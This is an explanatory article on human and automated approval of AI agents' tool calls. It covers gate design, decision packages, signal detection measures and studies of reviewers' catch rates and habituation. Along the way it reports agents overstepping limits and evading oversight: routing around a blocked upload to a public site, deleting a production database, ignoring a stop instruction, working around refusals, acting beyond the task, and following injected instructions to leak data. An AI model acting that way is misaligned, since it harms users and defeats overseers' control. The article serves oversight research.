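# Human approval of AI agent actions: designing the request and keeping supervisors competent

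## What is an approval step, and what is it meant to do?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task in several steps chosen by an AI model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as systems that take actions within an environment, such as a computer or a company's database. The model only produces text, so to change anything it needs tools, which are software that can run a command, send an email or edit a file. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. The model writes the tool's name and the details, such as the recipient, the file or the wording of the command, and the surrounding program executes the call.

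An approval step is a pause after an agent writes a tool call and before the call is executed, when a person must approve it. The message asking for approval is an approval request. The person who answers it is the supervisor, who may be the user who set the task, a developer, or an employee whose job is to answer such requests. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent systems in commercial use as of April 2026 and found approval requests in 15 of them. Some vendors now use an automated reviewer, a model or classifier that allows or blocks actions in place of a person or before a person is asked. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several of its subscription plans would use an automated reviewer by default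 from August.

The gate is the part of the program that decides when to stop. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the agent's model writes code, and the system scans it for calls to sensitive tools, such as those that write to a database. If it finds one, execution pauses until someone approves, unless the operator has configured automatic approval. Other designs filter actions before they reach a person. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), deny rules first block dangerous actions, and allow rules then let low-risk ones through. Only the remaining actions reach a human, so the supervisor never sees most of what the agent does.

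### Before, during and after

A person can also supervise an agent without approving its actions in advance. Under monitoring, the supervisor watches the agent work and can stop it or take over. Under later review, the supervisor reads the logs or the finished work and corrects what went wrong. Only approval holds an action back when the supervisor does nothing. A monitored agent carries on unless the supervisor intervenes, and a later reviewer can only repair the damage and try to prevent it from happening again.

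Later review, though, can reveal problems that no single approval request would show, such as unfair treatment of a group across many decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. The paper distinguishes it from real-time oversight, which can halt or override a single output. People also switch between forms of oversight. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of an Anthropic study, experienced users stop approving each step and let the agent run for long stretches, but interrupt it more often during complex tasks.

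Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give two reasons for requiring approval before an agent acts: some of its mistakes are hard or impossible to undo, and developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions it might produce. Wang and colleagues add that the supervisor often has information the software lacks. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project folder depends on how the user works, so a fixed rule cannot settle it. They conclude that human participation is necessary given current capabilities, but concede that existing methods of obtaining it work badly.

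Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", a term Mitchell and colleagues trace to several traditions with different aims. The human was there to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in autonomous weapons, and to supply feedback for training in machine learning. A click on "approve" can serve all three aims. It always authorises the action, but it prevents harm only if the same supervisor would have refused a harmful request. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main aim and judge oversight by how well it does so. This is a stricter test than whether a person was present, even where the law requires one. Gaube and colleagues warn of badly designed arrangements that give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

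### One deletion, two requests

Take an invented example. The manager of an online shop gives an agent an instruction: "Delete customers who haven't ordered in three years." The agent's model writes a database command, the gate fires, and the manager sees this:

> Allow this command?
>
> `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2023-10-01'`
>
> Yes / No

The command matches the instruction, so a careful manager who can read it would probably say yes. But the shop also sells subscriptions, and renewing a subscription does not update the column `last_order`. Some of the "old" customers paid last week. Here is a second request for the same action:

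| Part of the request | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Delete customers who haven't ordered in three years." |
| Exact action | Delete 41,200 records from the live customer database, using the command above. |
| Consequence | 2,300 of these customers paid for a subscription in the past month and would lose their accounts. The latest backup is four days old. |
| Evidence | The list of 2,300 accounts with payment dates; the search that found them; the backup log. |
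| Options | Delete only the 38,900 records without a recent payment (recommended). Move all 41,200 to an archive for 30 days. Delete all 41,200. Delete nothing. |

The first request is a speed bump, a step that requires a click or a wait but gives the supervisor little to decide with. Adding a ten-second countdown or making the manager type "DELETE" would not change that. The second is a decision package, an approval request that lets the supervisor decide by showing the exact action, its consequence, the evidence and the options.

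Deletion is a fairly easy case because the word sounds dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder one. A user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note with hidden instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is bland. The violation lies in where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier.

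Their remedy resembles the second request above. It quotes the user's restriction word for word, names the exact tool, file and recipient, and states the combined consequence in one place, with links to the events behind it. The facts come from a separate recorder, so the supervisor does not depend on the agent's account of what it did. In the shop example, if the agent had not checked subscriptions, a request it wrote by itself could look just as thorough and leave out the 2,300 customers.

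Practitioners use the term "decision package", which has no standard definition. *The Decision Packet* (2026), an essay by someone who runs several agents at once, uses "packet" for a page that gathers many questions, one to a row. The author had the idea after an agent stopped fourteen times to ask questions while checking the author's websites for broken links. Each row holds the item, a recommendation with its reasoning, evidence, the result of accepting or declining, the options and a space for notes. The author marks the recommendation but never preselects it, because a prefilled page would look complete before anyone had chosen.

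The term "speed bump" needs more care because some people use it as praise. Renée Richardson Gosline, a research scientist at MIT who has tested the idea with the consultancy Accenture, recommends adding speed bumps to work with AI so that people stop and think. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines its subject in the same words. A clearer name is deliberate friction, meaning effort or delay that a designer adds to make a person think. The countdown on the bare deletion request might be an attempt at deliberate friction, but it would still be a speed bump in the unfavourable sense because the manager would have nothing to think about.

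### Three things have to go right

An approval step can stop a harmful action only if the action triggers an approval request, the supervisor recognises the harm, and the refusal takes effect.

An approval gate may not trigger because its list of sensitive tools is incomplete, or because someone clicked "always allow" weeks ago. The agent's permissions can also be so broad that none of its actions require approval. Wang and colleagues cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025. They attribute the deletion to the settings of the agent's sandbox, the environment that limits what it can access. Those settings gave the agent write access to live systems during development work.

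To assess recognition, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available to the supervisor, whether the supervisor notices it, and whether the supervisor interprets it correctly. The bare deletion request fails the first test because the subscriptions don't appear on the screen, so even a careful manager would miss them. With the decision package, the manager could still skim past the figure of 2,300, or see it and assume that it refers to test accounts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion or its lack of a warning instead of checking for oneself, may also play a part. A manager who picks an option because it is the recommended one is showing this bias.

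A supervisor's refusal must also actually stop the action. Sterz and colleagues call this condition causal power and contrast it with "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that malfunctions. Blocking one of an agent's commands leaves the task unfinished, and the agent may look for another way to finish it. Anthropic describes a session among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which the automated reviewer blocked. An approval can also fail if the details of the action change after the supervisor has read them. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the exact details under review and check again if they change.

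Some made-up numbers show how the links combine. Let the gate fire on 95% of harmful actions, let the supervisor recognise 90% of those that reach the screen, and let 98% of refusals take effect. The approval step then stops

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84,

or 84% of harmful actions. Now let recognition fall to 20% and leave the rest alone:

0.95 × 0.20 × 0.98 ≈ 0.19.

Four out of five harmful actions get through. Even with a perfect gate and perfect refusal, only 20% would be stopped, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor, which here is recognition. The 20% guess for recognition is not especially pessimistic, since people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test with paid testers.

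### How to score a reviewer

That 13.6% is a catch rate, the share of harmful requests that a human or automated reviewer refuses. It counts only requests that reach the reviewer, so it overstates the protection whenever the gate lets a harmful action through without review or a refusal fails to stop one.

A supervisor who refuses every request has a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate means little without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the supervisor refuses. Hossain and colleagues measure approvals of both harmful and legitimate requests because an interface could reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything.

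Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A supervisor who refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A supervisor who refuses both kinds at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether that rate is 5% or 95%.

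d′ measures how well a supervisor tells harmful requests from harmless ones, separately from how readily they refuse. A supervisor who is more reluctant to refuse might turn down 50% of harmful requests and about 2% of harmless ones. The catch rate is far lower, but d′ is again about 2. This supervisor tells the two kinds apart just as well but demands more evidence before refusing, a threshold that researchers call the criterion. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* reports a similar leaning in fingerprint examiners, who erred towards answering "different" when they compared two prints, while novices erred towards "same". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same two measures to AI models that accept or reject another system's recommendations, so people and automated reviewers can be compared on the same scale. A training course that only makes supervisors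 more suspicious will raise both the catch rate and the false refusal rate, but it will not raise d′, because they have not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

When harm is rare, even a supervisor with a d′ of 2 can refuse far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a supervisor who refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones would refuse about 160 harmless requests in every 1,000, and would still miss the harmful one about one time in six.

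### Attention and competence

None of these scores shows why a supervisor missed something. A supervisor needs attention to examine a request and competence to recognize what is wrong with it. A manager who has forgotten how the shop records renewals could study the bare deletion command for ten minutes and find nothing wrong. Attention can flag within an afternoon and return after a rest, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that skill wears away over long use of the systems people are supposed to supervise.

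Unaided skill is how well a person detects errors without the usual AI assistance. It can decline for a long time without anyone noticing, because the assistance compensates for the decline. A tester can check for this by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among real cases under safe conditions to see whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that a miss should lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining. Which of those would help depends on the cause. For example, a longer break is unlikely to help a rested supervisor who has plenty of time and misses the same kind of error again.

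## What happens to approval requests in practice?

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The 13.6% catch rate comes from a test with a seeded error. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

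Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other cells of this table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
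| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An organisation could require every command to pass both checks. In this test, that would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. Adding human approval would have raised the share stopped by 0.6 of a percentage point, but a person would have had to answer a prompt for every command.

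The testers also did worst on the commands that the automated reviewer missed, refusing 6 of 116 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Multiplying miss rates can therefore make a second layer of review look more effective than it is. Here, multiplying the testers' miss rate (86.4%) by the automated reviewer's (11.0%) predicts that 100 commands would get past both, but 110 did.

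Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Routine prompts probably wore the testers down. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

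Anthropic also gives no false refusal rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d′, which measures how well they distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 4% of harmless prompts early on and 0.7% later, their d′ would be about 0.8 at both points, and only their willingness to refuse would have dropped. Dangerous commands get through whether testers have become worse at recognising them or less willing to refuse, but retraining them to recognise danger would do little in the second case.

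### How much weight the test can bear

The margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way, so chance is a smaller concern than the circumstances of the test. Anthropic tested its own product, and it published the result in the post announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default a week later. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database is at risk may well look harder. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual, and the command was clearly dangerous. The catch rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower.

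The test also measured people in the middle of a stream of routine prompts, so it can't show what a supervisor who gets two requests a week, each about something serious, would catch. The 17% from early in the sessions is the closest match and is still poor, but those prompts weren't necessarily the first ones testers saw, and testers may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts from other work.

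The 89% also needs some caution. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports a test of an earlier version of the automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. Real overreach is harder to spot than a planted command because it usually looks like a reasonable step towards the user's goal. The post acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Some of the 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some overreach, but a collection put together that way can't show how often.

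The developer Simon Willison, commenting on the August announcement on his weblog, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He called for more independent confirmation of a separate claim in the same post, that the automated reviewer resists instructions attackers hide in files and web pages.

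People did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no background in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including purchases, messages and deletions. Seven of the 18 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such actions (40.3%), so they caught about 60%.

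That is more than four times the figure for Anthropic's testers, even though overreach is subtler than a clearly dangerous command. But Yan's participants had easier conditions. They answered only 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire, and they had just practised on examples of each kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Seven of the 18 actions were bad, which gave them reason to stay alert, whereas a real supervisor may go weeks without seeing a bad action. Even under these conditions, they approved two in five of the actions they should have refused. The design that used an automated reviewer blocked about 6 percentage points less than the design that asked a person every time. This is the reverse of Anthropic's ranking, but a gap that small could easily be chance in a study of this size.

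Anthropic also compared manual and automated approval in real work. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity scale ran from 0, for a reversible change to a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company, with 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was lower with the automated reviewer at every severity level Anthropic tested.

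Those figures can't establish that the automated reviewer caused the difference. Users picked their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow that advice put their most dangerous work in the manual group. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. The figures do show that serious, unrequested harm occurred in sessions where a person was supposed to approve the actions.

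### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The company sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people review requests, because good and bad reviewers would look almost the same in the usage data. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses only that one and has an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful requests and never refuses a harmless one has a rate of about 99.99%.

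Real users refuse about 30 prompts in 1,000, far more than the perfect reviewer in this example. Either harmful requests are much more common than one in 1,000, or most refusals have nothing to do with harm. The second explanation fits the reasons developers give for interrupting an agent while it works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

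In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the direction of the work, and developers have opinions about that. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different library. To find out whether people are better at catching harm in plans than in single commands, someone would have to plant harmful steps in both and count how many people catch.

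The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Refusals more than halved in about five months, perhaps because users grew less careful. The agent may also have improved and proposed fewer actions worth refusing. And in March Anthropic introduced the automated reviewer, which gave people who dislike prompts an alternative, so the August figure may come from a different mix of users.

### What developers say they do

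Surveys can show whether people think they are reading approval requests, which approval rates can't. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In another part of the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half saying they read requests carefully.

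If everyone who claims to read carefully could also recognise a clearly dangerous command, a test like Anthropic's should find a catch rate of nearly 50%, even if everyone else missed everything. The actual rate was 13.6%. The people tested were not the people who described their reading habits, and someone can read a command closely without understanding it, but part of the gap is probably due to people overstating how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues suspect a similar bias in the share of people who admit to having become less careful, and say the figure of one third is likely an underestimate.

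In the same survey, 76.6% reported checking more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. This is sensible when the danger is visible in the request, but it fails in cases like the auditor example, where the tool, the recipient and the file name all looked ordinary.

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and changing production settings. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

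Among developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The sample is too small to show whether the two groups differ. Checking finished code seems to be a separate habit from checking what the agent does along the way. Code review can't replace reviewing the actions, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited logs of their agents' actions.

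Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents were not more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of such problems. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Because the survey covered people's habits at only one point in time, it can't establish that awareness causes carelessness. Still, the results make it doubtful that a warning campaign would help much.

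Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, less often approved four of the seven types of action without careful review. These four included destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Both surveys relied on volunteers and their memories. Wu and colleagues discarded most of their 583 submissions as careless, duplicated or otherwise suspect, including some whose text identified them as the work of bots. They also deliberately treat approval without close review as a habit, not an error. Approving the twentieth run of the same test suite without reading the prompt is reasonable, but a survey can't distinguish that from approving a deletion unread.

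### Prompts that never appear

All these figures concern requests that reached a person. Many never do, because users have told the program to stop asking.

The mildest way to reduce approval requests is an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. A rule might cover only a tool that formats code, or it might cover anything written in a certain scripting language. Because a script can do nearly anything, the broader rule removes most of the protection while appearing to make one exception. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules for scripting languages have much the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

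Users can then click "don't ask again" or switch to a mode that turns permission prompts off altogether. At some point, 62% of users had done one or the other for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Even new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarises an earlier Anthropic report on usage.

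These settings limit how many harmful actions even an excellent supervisor could stop. If harmful actions were spread evenly over sessions and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, a supervisor who caught every harmful action they were asked to approve would stop only 75% of the total. A supervisor with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would stop about 10% (0.75 × 0.136). Broad allow-rules in the remaining sessions would lower both figures. The even spread is a guess. People may turn prompts off mainly for throwaway projects, where little can go wrong, or mainly for long tasks, where the agent has more chances to do damage.

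Another problem with "Don't ask again" is that it turns one decision into a rule for commands the user hasn't seen yet. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to infer a stable preference from repeated approvals, since some of their interviewees clicked through prompts because the requests had become familiar or because they were rushing to deliver something. Of the survey respondents, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Others gave it but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits.

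Users sometimes believe an agent has an approval step when it has only been told to ask first. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A model can ignore an instruction to ask, whereas a gate in the surrounding program blocks the action until it is approved, whatever the model does.

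### Reports of damaged files

The consequences appear in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, which Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Most came from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet been shown to hurt anyone.

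The researchers then looked for causes, and a report could have several. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically, and in 31 the user got an uninformative prompt. Some reports involved both. A typical uninformative prompt asks permission to run a project's setup script. The command is short and familiar, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The prompt shows none of that code, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped the user.

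The 80 cases can't show whether turning prompts off makes agents more likely to destroy files, because the collection has no record of the sessions in which nothing happened. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports. If about a quarter of all sessions ran that way, as in Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, automatic approval would appear in roughly that share of reports even if prompts made no difference. The comparison is loose, since the reports cover many products and a longer period. It also understates the value of prompts in one respect, because nobody writes a report when a supervisor refuses a bad deletion.

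User review was also the least common of the three sources of trouble the researchers examined. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the program around it, such as incomplete filters and badly fitting restrictions, contributed to 218. In 56 reports, the model had failed to follow the user's explicit instructions. In 28 of those, the program had dropped the instruction from the model's working text when it condensed a long session.

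The collection does support one reason for requiring approval before an action, which is that the damage often can't be fully repaired afterward. Among reports of harm or demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Most users noticed the problem at once, but 10% found out only later, and another 8% had not noticed it when someone else reported it. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

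Users may switch off a protection that is too rigid. One user of the coding tool Cursor wanted the agent to clear out some duplicate files, but the available setting would also allow every later deletion. The user switched off the protection, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### After a refusal

One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a fault. Codex was in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and the interviewee refused several requests. After a while, the agent stopped asking but continued with the task. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals.

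This is one person's recollection, without logs, and the agent may have done nothing wrong. An agent that can't read one file may find the answer in another it is allowed to read, and most users would want it to try. The problem was that the interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent's new route stayed within the limit or bypassed it.

When Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over the decisions. Counting blocks is useful because repeated blocks may show that the agent is pursuing something the user doesn't want, even when each attempt looks harmless by itself.

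Agents also did more than people wanted when no request had been refused. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited the project's introductory page. Both agents stayed within their permitted access. The users had approved that access with a particular task in mind, but the permission system didn't record the task.

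Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify what a denial covers. A supervisor might want to stop an agent from opening the file that holds a password, or to rule out every step that depends on having the password. A single "deny" button doesn't distinguish between them, and an agent that interprets the denial narrowly will keep looking for the password elsewhere.

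## Why do people approve without checking?

Supervisors may approve without checking for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Some no longer notice the prompt, some read it and assume the action is probably harmless, and others have employers who give them no time to read it. Most of the research on these causes predates AI agents and comes from browser warnings, X-ray screening and hospital software, so some of it may not apply well to them.

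### Repeated prompts

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to a mental model that the brain forms when a person first sees a warning. The brain automatically compares later warnings with the model, and if they match, the person looks less closely. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found a large drop in activity in the visual areas after only the second exposure to a warning.

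Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while they rated the severity of security warnings. An eye tracker counted how many times their gaze came to rest on each image, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

Viewing 260 images a day in a scanner differs from ordinary computer use, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three Android apps each weekday, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on the four permissions,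 and they could lose course credit if they broke the rule too often.

At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design and to 76% among those whose warning kept changing its appearance.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so habituation doesn't require frequent prompts. Forbidden permissions weren't rare enough to explain the decline in rejections, since 37% of the warnings listed one. Rejections fell by 32 percentage points in the group whose warning always looked the same, and by only 11 in the group whose warning varied. About two-thirds of the first group's decline therefore seems to depend on the warning looking the same every time. Students in both groups may also have learned that breaking the rule had no consequences, since none of the apps did any damage, but that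 wouldn't explain the difference between the groups.

Designers can vary the appearance of approval requests. This may get a supervisor to look at a request, but it won't help them judge whether the command is safe. Showing fewer requests should also help, because the students were more likely to reject a risky app after a day or more without warnings.

Habits also spread from one kind of dialog to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested variants of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice look voluntary lowered the acceptance rate. A supervisor who has spent years clicking "OK" may therefore approve even an agent's first request out of habit. This may help explain why Anthropic's testers had a low catch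 rate even early in a session, before it fell further.

Still, people don't ignore every warning. Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts to browser security warnings, which they say users click through more than 90% of the time. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found lower rates across 25.4 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during normal browsing. Users clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

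Nearly all malware warnings were for sites that really were dangerous, but many SSL warnings were for legitimate sites that were set up incorrectly. Chrome also repeated its SSL warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered a user's exception by default. This inflates Chrome's click-through rate, because someone who clicks through the warning for the same site nine times is counted nine times.

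Chrome users clicked through warnings about the most common SSL error 82% of the time and warnings about expired certificates 57% of the time. They also dismissed the more common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as a sign of warning fatigue, but an expired certificate warning may also surprise people more, because it tends to appear on a site that worked the day before.

Technical skill did not obviously make people more careful with warnings. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, even though Linux does not protect people from fake login pages. This is a bad sign for approval steps that rely on developers' expertise to make them careful.

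### Rare harm

People also miss things because those things are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

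Experts do the same at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. About 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and all six found seven of them.

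The researchers concede that they couldn't avoid other differences between the clinic and the laboratory. They argue that motivation should have had the opposite effect, since the radiologists believed the patients in the clinic were real.

Readers who miss more targets when targets are rare may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes greater reluctance as the consistent finding of this research. When targets become rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, while their sensitivity, d′, stays about the same. The mammogram study fits this pattern less well. False alarms fell from 27% to 20%, a difference that could be chance, and the false-alarm and miss rates together imply that d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4.

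Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, give a rival explanation. They tested 60 people and attribute most missed rare targets to attention drifting from the task. Telling people how bad a miss would be can change how much evidence they demand, but it may not help someone whose attention has drifted.

Feedback seems to make people more reluctant to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which this reluctance grew only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. People who supervise agents rarely get explicit feedback, but seeing that nothing broke after, say, 200 approvals may have a similar effect.

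### The arithmetic of refusing

Even a supervisor who has lost no skill and is paying full attention can catch a smaller share of harmful requests when they are rare. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much smaller. Suppose the score x is how dangerous a request seems to the supervisor. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and on d′ for harmful ones. The supervisor refuses any request that scores above a threshold t.

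The best threshold is where approving and refusing have the same expected cost. With equal numbers of both kinds, a harmful request would be e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely as a harmless one to produce the score x. Refusing is worthwhile when this ratio is greater than

R = (harmless requests per harmful one) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a miss).

Setting the two equal, taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold:

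t = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′

If a supervisor has a d′ of 2 and treats both errors as equally bad, the threshold depends on how common harmful requests are. When half of all requests are harmful, R is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the threshold is 1. This threshold is one standard deviation below the average harmful request, so the supervisor catches about 84% of harmful requests. When one request in 100 is harmful, R is 99, its logarithm is about 4.6, and the threshold rises to about 1 + 4.6/2 = 3.3. The supervisor then catches only about 10% of harmful requests.

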